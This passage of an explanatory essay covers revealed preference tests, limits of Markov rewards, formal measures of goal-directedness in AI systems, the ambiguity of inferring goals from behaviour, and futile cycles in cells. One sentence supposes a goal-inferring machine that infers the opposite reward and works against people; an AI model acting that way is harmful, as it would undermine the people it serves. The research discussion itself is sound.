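This function reaches its highest affordable value at each of the two purchases. Other functions also fit, but they share some predictions about what the buyer will do next. Suppose both prices are now 1 and the buyer spends 7. The bundle (2, 4) would cost only 6, so the buyer must prefer whatever they buy to (2, 4). But any bundle that costs 7 and has three or fewer units of the second good would have cost at most 10 on the first occasion, when the buyer chose (2, 4). The buyer must therefore take more than three units of the second good, or no increasing utility function fits their purchases.

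If an increasing function fits a finite set of purchases made at fixed prices, so does one that is continuous and concave. Concave means roughly that the buyer never prefers extremes to a mixture. Such purchases therefore can't show that a buyer who satisfies GARP lacks a continuous, concave function.

With a narrower class of utility functions, a single purchase can fail the test. Dziewulski and colleagues give the example of someone who buys claims that pay out according to which of two equally likely things happens, such as heads or tails. A claim that pays 1 on heads costs 2, and a claim that pays 1 on tails costs 1. The person buys one claim on heads. One purchase can't violate GARP, but this one fails if we allow only functions that favour better odds of more money. The same money would have bought two claims on tails, which are just as likely to pay out and pay twice as much.

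### How badly a buyer fails

One contradiction in a thousand purchases violates GARP, even if it cost the buyer only a penny. Economists therefore often report Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost-efficiency index. To calculate it, they treat a bundle as one the buyer turned down only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the buyer spent, whereas the GARP test includes every affordable bundle. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear (strictly, the upper limit of such values).

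In the worked case, each rejected bundle cost 8 when the buyer spent 10. If e is 0.9, bundles that cost less than 9 still count as strictly worse, and the purchases conflict. If e is 0.8, the limit falls to 8, so neither rejected bundle counts as strictly worse and the conflict disappears. The index is therefore 0.8, so the purchases fit a buyer who may waste up to a fifth of their money.

A lower threshold makes the claim easier to satisfy. Researchers often accept an index of 0.95, but a buyer who has to reach only 0.5 could pass with much worse choices. Researchers therefore also need to fix the threshold before looking at the data.

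### Test power

Passing a test means little if almost any behaviour would pass. *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?* (Beatty and Crawford, 2011) points out that when purchases satisfy the revealed preference conditions, it's hard to know whether economic theory has succeeded or almost any purchases would have satisfied them.

In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed measuring a test's power as the chance that a buyer who chose at random would fail it. The random buyer spends the whole budget, with every point on the budget line equally likely. With the two price lists above and 10 to spend each time, the budget lines cross at 3⅓ units of each good. The buyer fails only if each purchase could also have been afforded at the other list's prices. This is true of one third of each line, so the chance of failing is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and eight random buyers in nine would pass.

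More observations make the test harder to pass by chance. Suppose a random buyer faces each price list five times. They avoid a contradiction only if all five choices on one of the lists fall outside the third in question, so their chance of failing is (1 − (2/3)⁵)², or about 75 per cent. With ten purchases at each list, it is about 97 per cent. Passing after twenty purchases is therefore much better evidence than passing after two.

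Varying prices makes it possible to violate GARP only if the budget lines cross. If a buyer's income rises while prices stay the same, each new budget line lies entirely outside the old one and no choices can violate GARP. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013) used Bronars's method in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* and found that random choosers would fail 75 per cent of the time in an experiment on generosity and 91 per cent in one on risky prizes, which had more budgets.

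However, people who don't maximise utility may not choose uniformly at random. If the budget lines cross far from where people actually choose, a test can look powerful and still miss their mistakes. Andreoni and colleagues recommend also creating artificial buyers by mixing different people's real choices, then checking how many fail the test.

For example, suppose one person takes (2, 4) at the first prices and (2, 6) at the second, while another takes (6, 2) and then (4, 2). Both pass. Combining either person's first choice with either person's second gives four possible buyers. One of them, who takes (2, 4) and then (4, 2), fails, so the power is 25 per cent by this measure, compared with 11 per cent for random choices. If both people had taken (6, 2) at the first prices and (2, 6) at the second, no mixture would fail and the power would be zero. Mixing can also exaggerate the power,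 because it combines the choices of people who like different goods, so one proposed version mainly mixes people who made similar choices elsewhere.

Reinhard Selten's measure of predictive success, which Beatty and Crawford adopt, accounts for a test's power by subtracting the share of possible behaviour that the theory allows from the share of people who pass. The two-purchase test allows 8/9 of all possible pairs of purchases, so the theory scores about 0.11 if everyone passes. If 85 per cent pass, it scores below zero, because people buying at random would pass slightly more often.

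Power also depends on which deviation from the theory one wants to detect. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, compare a shopper who passes after ten purchases to a student who passes a ten-question multiple-choice exam by guessing. They simulated shoppers whose choices differed smoothly from utility maximisation and counted how many purchases it took to detect the deviation nine times in ten. When the deviations were small, testing for utility maximisation of any kind required large samples, but testing for expected utility required only modest ones, because a more specific theory is easier to refute. When the deviations were large, both tests needed relatively few purchases.

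*Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) reverses the burden of proof. It starts with the hypothesis that a consumer behaves randomly and accepts approximate utility maximisation only if the purchases are strong enough evidence against randomness, so passing the test on two purchases wouldn't be enough.

The same calculation applies to the robot and its three rooms. Of the 27 possible last-step rules, 6 fail the test, so a rule picked at random would fail 22 per cent of the time. If the rooms must all have different values, 24 rules fail, or 89 per cent. Both versions test whether the robot maximises a utility function over rooms, but passing the second is much stronger evidence.

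### What rewards on states and actions can't express

Another way to restrict the utility function is to limit how much it can depend on the past. Designers of reinforcement learning systems commonly use a Markov reward, which depends on the current state and action but not on what came before. The agent maximises the total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* proved that any policy that also ignores the past is optimal for some Markov reward, but the restriction does rule out some patterns of behaviour.

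Imagine a robot that drives round a loop with two junctions. At each junction it can turn left or right, and both roads lead to the other junction. Its task is to turn the same way at both, either left or right. We want a reward that makes "always left" and "always right" optimal and any mixture worse.

No Markov reward can make "always left" and "always right" optimal without also making a mix of the two optimal. Both roads from a junction lead to the same place, so a turn affects the total reward only through its own reward. If "always left" and "always right" are both optimal, left and right must earn the same at each of the two junctions. Turning left at one and right at the other therefore earns just as much, so it is optimal too.

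*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by David Abel and colleagues, considers three ways of describing a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of histories. For each, it identifies tasks that no Markov reward can express. It also gives efficient methods for finding a suitable reward when one exists, or showing that none does.

Suppose an observer starts the robot many times, and it sometimes goes left all the way round and sometimes right, but never mixes the two. The only Markov rewards that fit this behaviour make mixing just as good, so they don't explain why the robot never mixes. If the state also includes the robot's last turn, a reward of 1 for repeating that turn does explain it. The claim that the robot maximises a Markov reward can therefore be tested only if the observer decides beforehand what the state includes.

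In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Bowling and colleagues asked what has to be true of preferences over histories for a Markov reward to represent them. The four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms aren't enough. An additional axiom is needed about time, which allows the utility of a history to be written as:

utility of a history = reward for its first step + discount × utility of the rest

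If two histories begin with the same step, that step's reward cancels out when we compare them. The step can shrink the difference in value between the two continuations, but it can't reverse which continuation is better. The robot at the junctions breaks this rule because it prefers left after left and right after right. Its preferences can still satisfy all four original axioms if the outcomes are whole histories. Predicting that an AI will act as though it had a Markov reward therefore requires an assumption that the usual coherence arguments don't justify.

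### Rewards for the environment

A Markov reward function can still reward a robot for whatever it does, as the example of staying in a room showed. To prevent this, Kosoy allows only "instrumental" reward functions, which depend on the state of the environment (roughly, what could happen next given what the agent does) rather than on the agent's own past behaviour. Kosoy thinks these model goal-directedness better than ordinary reward functions do.

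In a simple version for the three rooms, the reward at each step depends only on which room the robot has reached. The robot that always stays put then fails the test, even if there are rewards along the way. On the last step, staying put is optimal in every room only if all three rooms earn the same reward. The robot's position before that step then doesn't affect what it can earn later, so the same argument applies to each earlier step. Only rewards that are the same for all three rooms fit this behaviour, and we can exclude those in advance.

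Shah's twitching robot fails in the same way if it stays and twitches in whichever room we put it, even though it could leave. We can't use a reward for the twitches themselves if they leave no trace in the environment. But if a camera in the room records them, the recording is part of the environment, and a reward for ending up with exactly that recording fits the robot's behaviour perfectly.

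## Judging a utility function by simplicity and prediction

A utility function that rewards one exact recording of a robot's twitches has to include a description of that recording, so it is at least as long as a plain list of the twitches and predicts nothing more. Another way to deal with such functions is to allow every utility function but favour those that are shorter and predict more. On this proposal, a system is a utility maximiser to the degree that a simple utility function predicts its behaviour better than rival descriptions do.

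### The intentional stance

The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do, given its beliefs and desires. Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

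*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. A falling stone follows a parabola. Saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it takes that path and not another, so Newton's laws do better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A computer that plays games well is a natural case for the intentional stance. For example, the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a very long list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

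In an online discussion of Dutch books, one participant used simplicity to defend utility theory against the charge that it is empty. They pointed out that assuming simple goals and beliefs leads to very different predictions than assuming simple policies. The claim about AI then becomes that a simple utility function will tend to explain what highly capable systems do. That claim could be false. The participant didn't think the usual coherence arguments supported it, and wasn't sure whether anyone could adapt them to do so.

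Another participant objected that many people live by rules such as "never lie", which are simple to state but very complicated to express as utility functions. The first agreed that a simple policy often predicts such people better, and recommended using utility functions where simple policies predict behaviour poorly. So a person can fail this test if they are easier to predict from their rules than from their goals.

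### An example in bits

If a description assigned probability p to a choice before the agent made it, recording the choice takes log₂(1/p) bits. When the description makes a confident prediction, recording the choice takes few bits if the prediction is right and many if it is wrong.

Suppose a system makes 20 choices between two options. Guessing costs one bit each time, or 20 bits. A goal predicts 19 of the choices correctly, each with 95 per cent confidence, so recording the choices costs:

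19 × log₂(1/0.95) + 1 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 1.4 + 4.3 = 5.7 bits

That is 14.3 bits fewer than guessing. If the goal takes 8 bits to state, the net saving is about 6 bits. The table compares the goal with the habit of taking the left-hand option, which predicts 15 choices correctly at 75 per cent confidence, and with the utility function "do exactly what was done".

| Description | Bits to state it | Bits to record the choices | Saving over guessing |
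|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| The goal | 8 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| The habit | 3 | 16.2 | 0.8 |
| "Do exactly what was done" | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Each bit saved doubles the odds, so a saving of 6.3 bits favours the goal over guessing by about 77 to 1. If the system makes 20 more choices and the goal predicts them equally well, the saving rises to 20.5 bits. The function that copies the record still saves nothing, because it gets longer with every choice.

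The goal also has to save more bits than other explanations of the same choices. If the 3-bit habit had predicted 19 choices out of 20, it would have saved 11.3 bits, and we would have had no reason to talk about goals, just as we have none with the twitching robot.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. A device is a rule that goes straight from inputs to outputs. An agent has a utility function and acts to increase it. If both are equally likely to begin with, then after watching the system:

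P(agent) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

M(device) is the average probability of the observed behaviour across all possible devices, weighted by how plausible each device was beforehand. M(agent) is the same kind of average over possible goals.

Agents can make mistakes. Each takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and another action with probability ε. Since the observer doesn't know ε, the method averages over all its possible values. If there are always two options and one is better, an agent that takes the better one k times out of T gets the probability:

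1 / ((T + 1) × C(T, k))

C(T, k) is the number of ways to pick k things from T. For 19 out of 20, the result is 1/(21 × 20) = 1/420, which takes 8.7 bits. The earlier figure was only 5.7 bits because the observer already knew to be 95 per cent confident. Without that knowledge, the goal saves about 3 bits instead of 6.

In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose its next move by looking only at its last move and the square ahead. An agent wanted to reach one of the four balloons. The experimenters chose the triangle's path themselves and calculated how well each kind of description predicted it. Converted to bits, the costs were:

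| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turning at each wall | 29 | 66 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| To the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 121 | 104 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 93 | 44 |
| 100 random steps | 204 | 208 |

The roundabout route took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, yet it favoured the agent by 17 bits, compared with 10 for the direct route. A goal has more chances to predict something over a long route, which can make up for the agent's inefficiency.

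The fifth result depends on letting agents change their goals. If each agent has to keep one goal, the number of bits needed rises from 44 to 133 and the device does better. Each change of goal takes some bits, so an agent that changed goals constantly would lose its advantage over the device.

Two of the results show how much the method's verdict depends on which descriptions it compares. The triangle that turns at walls could be described as trying to avoid them, but avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals. The method also gave a 92 per cent probability that the randomly moving triangle was a device, although neither description was any good. Both took more than the 200 bits needed to encode 100 moves by guessing among four directions.

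The experiments gave the four goals equal weight, so they didn't test a preference for simple goals. The paper discusses such a preference only in theory, where each device or utility function gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. But a device can be any program, including one that combines a general planning method with a goal, so devices can imitate any agent. Describing a system as an agent could then never beat describing it as a device by more than the length of the planning method in bits.

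One remedy is to penalise devices for computing time as well, since planning is slow. But the scheme doesn't penalise agents for time spent planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, the paper suggests penalising agents twice for the length of their utility function. No set of penalties is obviously correct, and whether something is classed as an agent or a device can depend on which ones the observer picks.

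### Kosoy's measure

Kosoy measures how much harder it is to match a system's achievements than to state what it wants. Let C be a measure of complexity that counts a program's length and also charges for the time and memory it needs. A policy has "goal-directed intelligence" of at least g if there is a utility function U and a set of beliefs for which every policy that does at least as well satisfies:

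C(the other policy) ≥ C(U) + cost of the beliefs + g

The penalty on the beliefs is how far they depart from a standard starting point that favours simple environments. Without this penalty, an observer could explain any action by supposing that the system expected a disaster if it did anything else.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a chess program's goal takes 1,000 bits to describe and its beliefs take 2,000, and that every program that plays as well has a complexity of at least 50,000 bits. Then g is 47,000. If we use Shah's construction, the utility function is about as complex as the policy, so g is about zero. The twitching robot also has a g of about zero, because a tiny program can do everything it does. Kosoy thinks one can prove that policies chosen at random will rarely have a high g.

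The penalties for time and memory matter in chess because a short program could play perfectly given unlimited time to search every possible game. Kosoy later found that the definition also makes sense without those penalties if the standard prior covers so many possible environments that no program can compute it. In that version, only a policy that no program can carry out is perfectly goal-directed.

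Nobody has a general method for finding the shortest program that does a given job, and Kosoy listed the difficulty of calculating g as an open problem. Kosoy has since proposed another measure, ADAM. A commenter on *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023* worries that some very agentic programs might score low on it because their optimisation methods are short.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

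Researchers can calculate the measure that MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose, at least in small environments. It compares how well two models predict a system. One model chooses at random. The other chooses in a way that achieves a certain level of utility but is otherwise as random as possible, which is where the name "maximum entropy" comes from. For a single decision, the second model's probabilities are:

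P(d) = exp(β × EU(d)) / the sum of exp(β × EU) over all options

EU(d) is the expected utility of option d, and β is how strongly utility affects the choice. At β = 0 the model chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches a perfect maximiser. The system's score is the average advantage of the second model over the first, using whichever β predicts best:

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln P(d) − ln(1/n)]

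Here n is the number of options, and the advantages at successive decisions are added up.

The paper's example is a mouse that goes towards a piece of cheese 80 per cent of the time. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1, the best β is ln 2, which makes the odds of approaching the cheese 2 to ½, or 4 to 1, as observed. The average log probability is −0.50, against −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69. In bits, these scores are about 0.28 and 1. The 20 choices in the earlier example would score 14.3 bits in total if they all had equal stakes.

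With this measure, the researchers specify beforehand which facts the utility function may depend on, rather than penalising its length. A footnote mentions penalising complicated functions as an alternative. If the utility function may depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are three cases: the mouse prefers to get it, prefers not to, or doesn't care. If the utility function may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, as with Shah's construction. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think we would learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

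The experiments used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which a program has to get from one corner to another past a cliff while the wind blows it off course. The program gets 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for falling off the cliff and −1 for any other square. With this reward as the utility function, a program that acted randomly a tenth of the time scored 2.4, one that did so half the time scored 0.2, and one that did so seven tenths of the time scored almost nothing. When a neural network searched for the utility function over squares that best predicted each program, the scores were 26.1, 2.9 and 0.1.

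In the second experiment, the goal covered between one and four squares and the programs were optimal:

| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward mostly falls as the goal grows, because a bigger goal is easier to reach by luck. But the programs kept heading for the nearest part of the goal, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted their moves better. The utility function that best predicts a program therefore need not be the reward it is optimal for. The search can also miss the best function, as it did when the goal was a single square and it found a function that scored 34.3, although the actual reward scored 37.8.

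An optimal program scored 37.8, but one that acted randomly a tenth of the time, apparently on the same task, scored only 2.4. A likely reason is that the model assigns low probability to serious mistakes, and a random step beside a cliff can be a serious mistake. A low score may therefore mean only that a system makes mistakes that are improbable under the model.

### The language of description

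The length of a goal depends on the language we write it in. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that for any explanation, one could invent a language that writes it as "0" and makes every other explanation extremely long. If the goal in the earlier example takes 15 bits to write instead of 8, it adds more bits than the 14.3 it saves in prediction.

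The usual reply is that this problem goes away with enough evidence. Moving from one general programming language to another changes lengths by at most a fixed amount, whereas a goal that keeps predicting well keeps gaining bits. After 40 choices at the same success rate, the goal has gained 28.5 bits, which is more than the 15. Orseau and colleagues make this argument for their own method, and Kosoy's score also changes by only a fixed amount between languages. But that amount can be arbitrarily large, so an observer who has only 20 choices to go on may not have enough evidence to outweigh it.

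How simple a goal looks also depends on the observer's concepts. *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* describes an observer who knows only Newton's physics watching an agent that understands quantum mechanics. If the agent builds quantum computers, the observer may think it has a strong and specific liking for odd arrangements of matter. The same goal could seem quite ordinary to an observer who has the concept of a quantum computer.

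### Telling goals from mistakes

A further problem remains however much behaviour we observe. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows a person's complete policy and wants to work out what the person wants. To do that, the observer has to split the policy into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes. But any reward function fits any policy with the right planner.

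One might hope that the simplest split would be the right one. But three of the simplest are useless:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Follows this policy whatever the reward | Always 0 |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the policy's action, 0 for any other |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the policy's action, 0 for any other |

Anyone who has the policy can write any of these splits with a few extra lines of code, so they are hardly longer than the policy. No other split can be much shorter than the policy, because running its planner on its reward produces the policy.

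Even a sensible split has an opposite that is about equally simple. A chess player who usually wins might want to win and choose good moves, or might want to lose and always choose the moves that are worst for losing. The two explanations differ by only two minus signs. The measure MacDermott and colleagues propose has the same symmetry, since a mouse that always runs away from cheese scores the same as one that always goes to it.

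Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the split most people would accept is much more complex than the useless ones, mainly because it has to include a lot of detail about human error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how large this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to treat the effect as a mistake, even though the policy is equally consistent with people really valuing chocolate more if their number is high.

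All these splits predict the same behaviour. We can therefore still test whether a simple goal predicts a system well, but a successful prediction can't by itself establish that the system wants what the utility function ranks highest. This matters to anyone who plans to build a machine that infers people's goals and pursues them, because a machine that inferred the opposite reward would work against those people.

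Fixing the planner in advance removes the ambiguity. The agents in *Agents and Devices* err at random, and in the maximum entropy model errors are more frequent when they lose little reward. But people make some mistakes systematically. If a chess player always falls into the same trap, anyone who infers the player's goals by allowing only for random errors will eventually conclude that the player likes being trapped. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour that don't come from observation. They think people must already share such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and where others go wrong.

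Kosoy hoped that the choice between utility functions would matter little when intelligence was high. The conjecture was that if two utility functions both gave a policy a high enough score, behaviour that was best by one would be nearly the best by the other. Kosoy later wrote that the formal statement was probably false, though a different version might work.

Other researchers accept that a system can have many interpretations. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), treating a system as having beliefs is optional, but anyone who does so must be consistent. When the system receives new information, it must be possible to interpret it as updating those beliefs correctly. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) expresses doubt that agents can be separated from non-agents, even in principle.

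### Lookup tables and simple goals

If the rules for what counts as a utility function are loose enough, a weak chess program maximises utility as well as a strong one. The essay *What do people mean when they say that something will become more...* compares Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, with Stockfish, a much stronger modern program. If each program's utility function is just a table of the move it prefers in every position, both maximise utility perfectly. Requiring a program's preferences to stay the same over time doesn't distinguish the two, because neither table ever changes.

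Penalising length helps. A table of every chess position would be enormous, but "win at chess" is short and predicts both programs fairly well. One reply to the essay suggests adding a number for playing strength, as in "win at chess, with a rating of 1950". On this view, each exception we have to add to predict a system makes it less of a maximiser. Some Go programs, for example, play brilliantly but behave as if certain circular patterns of stones were unbeatable. Stating this exception takes extra bits, but it is worth adding if it predicts enough moves.

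The answer then depends on the observer, as it does in Fernandez's proposal. A superintelligent AI might see many exceptions in a person's behaviour that someone much less intelligent would miss.

The essay rejects simplicity as a standard of rationality. If one person wants their coins to be worth as much as possible and another wants theirs to have the greatest total size, neither is more rational for having the simpler goal. The essay would instead require preferences that don't change over time or with tiny differences in the situation.

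This is a good objection to calling simple goals more rational, but simplicity can still affect how soon an observer has enough evidence of a goal. Suppose the value goal takes 8 bits to state and the size goal takes 12, and both collectors are equally consistent from the beginning, each acting on their goal in 19 choices out of 20. After 20 choices, the first goal has saved 6.3 bits and the second 2.3. After 100 choices, the savings are about 63 and 59 bits.

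### Prediction in new environments

A utility function can score well because an observer fitted it to past behaviour. It is harder to predict what a system will do in an environment where nobody has seen it act.

Suppose the cheese is on the left for 20 runs and the mouse goes left every time. "Go left" and "get the cheese" predict these runs equally well, and "go left" is probably shorter. The cheese is then on the right for ten more runs. If the mouse follows it every time, and each description gives its predictions a probability of 95 per cent, recording the new runs takes 0.7 bits with "get the cheese" and 43 bits with "go left". If the mouse keeps going left, the two figures are swapped. The function that copies the first 20 runs makes no prediction about the new ones.

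The maximum entropy score applies only to the situations a system actually meets. As MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge, two almost identical policies can therefore get very different scores. One different move at the start may send them to different parts of the environment. They suggest measuring what happens when someone deliberately changes the environment. This follows earlier work by Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent as a system that adapts to such changes. The system's true goal should still predict its behaviour well after a change, even where a false goal fails because it only coincided with the true one in familiar surroundings.

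A goal that passes this test in many new environments is evidence about how the system works. A simple habit can't produce such behaviour, and the system can't have stored an answer for every situation if there are too many. It must be computing its action from the target's location. This doesn't show that the system calculates expected utilities. AlphaGo's policy network can respond well to new positions, but it computes a move directly from the position without comparing possible futures.

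Failing the test is harder to interpret. A mouse that still goes left after the cheese has moved may have a habit, or it may want to be in the left-hand corner. Blocking the way to the corner would help distinguish the two.

Researchers can also examine a program's internals. Xu and Rivera, in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), note that the agent-and-device method had been tried only in small grids. They attempted experiments in more complex environments and examined the policies' internals as well as their behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues thought in 2024 that behavioural methods were still more practical, because research on how neural networks work internally was at an early stage. They planned to let the utility function depend on a network's internal states, which might reveal a goal defined by something the researchers hadn't thought to measure.

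## What expected utility theory predicts in cells, animals and people

A utility function that fits one set of choices must still be tested on whether it predicts the next set. In September 2021, during a text chat about the future of AI, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether expected utility theory as a whole had ever passed such a test. They debated the question for most of an hour without agreeing.

### A request for predictions

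Ngo asked whether expected utility theory's successes in economics were important evidence for it. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo space programme was much better evidence, because evolution had shaped humans to run around the savanna and they had also gone to the moon. He took this as a sign that the structure behind their behaviour was simple enough to work far outside the conditions that produced it.

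Ngo replied that he wanted examples of people using the theory to make predictions that came true. He said he would find it very strange if a theory used to make such strong claims about things nobody can check yet did not help us understand things we can check now.

Yudkowsky answered that this doesn't happen often, because people have usually made the same predictions already on shallower grounds. For example, evolutionary psychology predicts that people will enjoy sex. Yudkowsky pointed out that no other theory of the mind specifically predicts this and that organisms might have wanted to roll down hills instead, but a sceptic will call the prediction common sense. He said utility theory likewise predicts that people want some things more than others, think some events more likely than others, and favour routes that are likely to get them what they want most. It also predicts that if a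 regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for another.

Ngo accepted that most of a good theory's predictions won't be new and that fitting known facts counts in its favour. But clever people have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits the facts they already have, and he knew of almost no reliable safeguard except advance prediction. Yudkowsky objected that we have only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and humans, and we already know how both turned out. Ngo thought this made it worse that nobody had used the theory to predict anything new about either.

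Yudkowsky then asked whether numbers, addition and probability were deep theories too. Ngo said they were, and that all three had led to successful new predictions. For probability, he cited applications of the central limit theorem, which says roughly that the average of many independent quantities tends to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that he could then cite every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success for the theory, such as those that calculate when to stop searching and accept an offer. He considered this an easy debating point, and not very relevant to whether an advanced AI would work that way. Ngo thought such examples were better than nothing.

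Yudkowsky said he would love to have a theory with detailed predictions confirmed by experiment, and that he was less confident because he didn't have one. If this were thermodynamics, he would just say that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. Ngo said he was unsure whether expected utility theory was deep or shallow.

Yudkowsky's regulation example rules out a person who wants money but gives up at the first obstacle, so it tests only for goal-directedness. Someone who has circular preferences over fruit, or who can't compare an egg with an album, would look for a way round the regulation just as eagerly.

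Earlier in the chat, Ngo had suggested that people who feel they mustn't kill might be an exception to the theory, because they don't usually think of not killing as a means to anything. Yudkowsky replied that such people still have a goal-seeking structure but are not fully aware of it. An instinct may well have a purpose its owner doesn't notice, but if any unnoticed purpose will do, no instinct can count as an exception. To test the theory, somebody has to name the purpose first and then check whether the instinct serves it.

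### Prices inside a bacterium

After the transcript appeared online, John Wentworth offered the kind of prediction Ngo had asked for. Bacteria need resources such as energy, amino acids and membrane lipids, and they can often convert one resource into another and back. Wentworth predicted that a bacterium won't waste energy by running both conversions at once. More generally, he predicted that an observer could assign a value to each resource so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose inputs are worth more than its outputs. He had seen no experimental results on this, so he asked readers to treat it as an advance prediction.

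Suppose it takes one unit of energy to turn A into B, and turning B back into A recovers none of it. Let a, b and e be the values of A, B and a unit of energy. The two reactions are worth running only if:

A to B: b ≥ a + e
B to A: a ≥ b

Together these give e ≤ 0, so a cell that runs both reactions at once behaves as if energy were worthless or harmful. It loses energy in the same way that the fruit trader loses cents in the money pump.

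The values also restrict how a cell chooses between pathways. Suppose the first pathway uses one unit of energy to turn A into B, and a second uses three. Using the second makes sense only if b ≥ a + 3e. But if the first has spare capacity, the cell should already have used it until b ≤ a + e. Both conditions can hold only if e ≤ 0, so a cell that values energy shouldn't use the second pathway while the first has spare capacity.

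The predictions so far concern utility without uncertainty. Wentworth's example for expected utility is a stored resource such as fat. Its present value should be a probability-weighted average of its values in the environments the organism might face next. Suppose a unit of fat is worth 10 in a lean season and 2 in a good one. If the organism acts as though a lean season has a 25 per cent chance, fat is worth 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 now. The theory predicts that the same 25 per cent will fit how the organism values everything else it stores.

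Wentworth expected exceptions, especially in the networks cells use for signalling, where a cell may burn energy to respond quickly. If the prediction failed in metabolism, he thought biologists would probably discover that the organism was doing something useful they hadn't understood. One commenter objected that the theory would then survive even when its prediction was false. Wentworth answered that this expectation was falsifiable too. If biologists investigated an anomaly and found nothing new, that would be "a very big strike against expected utility theory".

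Looking for a hidden cause is a reasonable response to a failed prediction, as long as the search could fail to find one. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this, and in 1846 observers found Neptune within a degree of that position. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, and Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain it. Nobody found Vulcan, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity.

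### Futile cycles

For decades, biochemists have studied the pattern Wentworth ruled out, which they call a "futile cycle". In a well-known case, one enzyme attaches a phosphate group to a sugar, using up a molecule of ATP, which carries energy in cells. A second enzyme removes the phosphate without recovering the ATP. If both enzymes are active, the cell releases the ATP's energy as heat and ends up with the sugar it started with.

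Cells have ways to limit this. In the liver, a single signalling molecule activates the first enzyme and inhibits the second, so the two enzymes usually don't work at full strength at the same time. This is roughly what Wentworth predicted, although any theory in which natural selection reduces waste would predict it too.

Some organisms do run the cycle at a high rate. Clark and colleagues (1973) gave bumblebees radioactively labelled glucose and measured how fast the sugar went round the cycle in their flight muscles:

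| Condition | Cycling (micromoles per minute per gram of muscle) |
|---|---|
| Flying | None detected |
| Resting at 27°C | 0 |
| Resting at 21°C | 0.48 |
| Resting at 5°C | 10.4 |

The usual explanation is that the cycle produces heat, which a bee needs before it can take off on a cold day. If heat has a value, the cycle is no longer a waste. With this addition, the model also predicts that cycling should stop when the bee is warm, and the measurements agree. But later measurements of the enzymes in other bumblebee species have led some researchers to doubt that the cycle could provide more than a small part of the heat.

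Yeast has a different use for a futile cycle. Cells use ATP in the early steps of breaking down glucose and make more than they used in the later ones. Van Heerden and colleagues (2014), in *Lost in Transition*, found that when glucose suddenly becomes available, the early steps can run faster than the later ones, leaving some cells stuck and unable to grow. Burning ATP in a futile cycle for a short time makes this less likely. A set of values calculated for steady conditions would leave out this benefit, which comes only while conditions are changing.

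Bacteria often waste energy. In *The Energy Spilling Reactions of Bacteria and Other Organisms* (2007), James Russell reviewed evidence that they often produce less than a third of the new cell material expected from the energy they consume. Waste is common when they have plenty of sugar but too little nitrogen to grow. *Streptococcus bovis*, for example, lets protons leak in through its membrane and uses ATP to pump them out again. In Wentworth's terms, energy that a cell can't use may have a value of zero, and the round trip is allowed only when e ≤ 0. The value may even be negative, since the few species that don't burn off the surplus can die in these conditions.

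These cases are consistent with Wentworth's prediction, but in each one a biologist had to add something to the list of what the cell values or to the conditions it faces. An observer who could make such additions without checking them would never find a wasteful cell. Biologists can check the addition for spilling by making energy scarce and seeing whether the waste stops.

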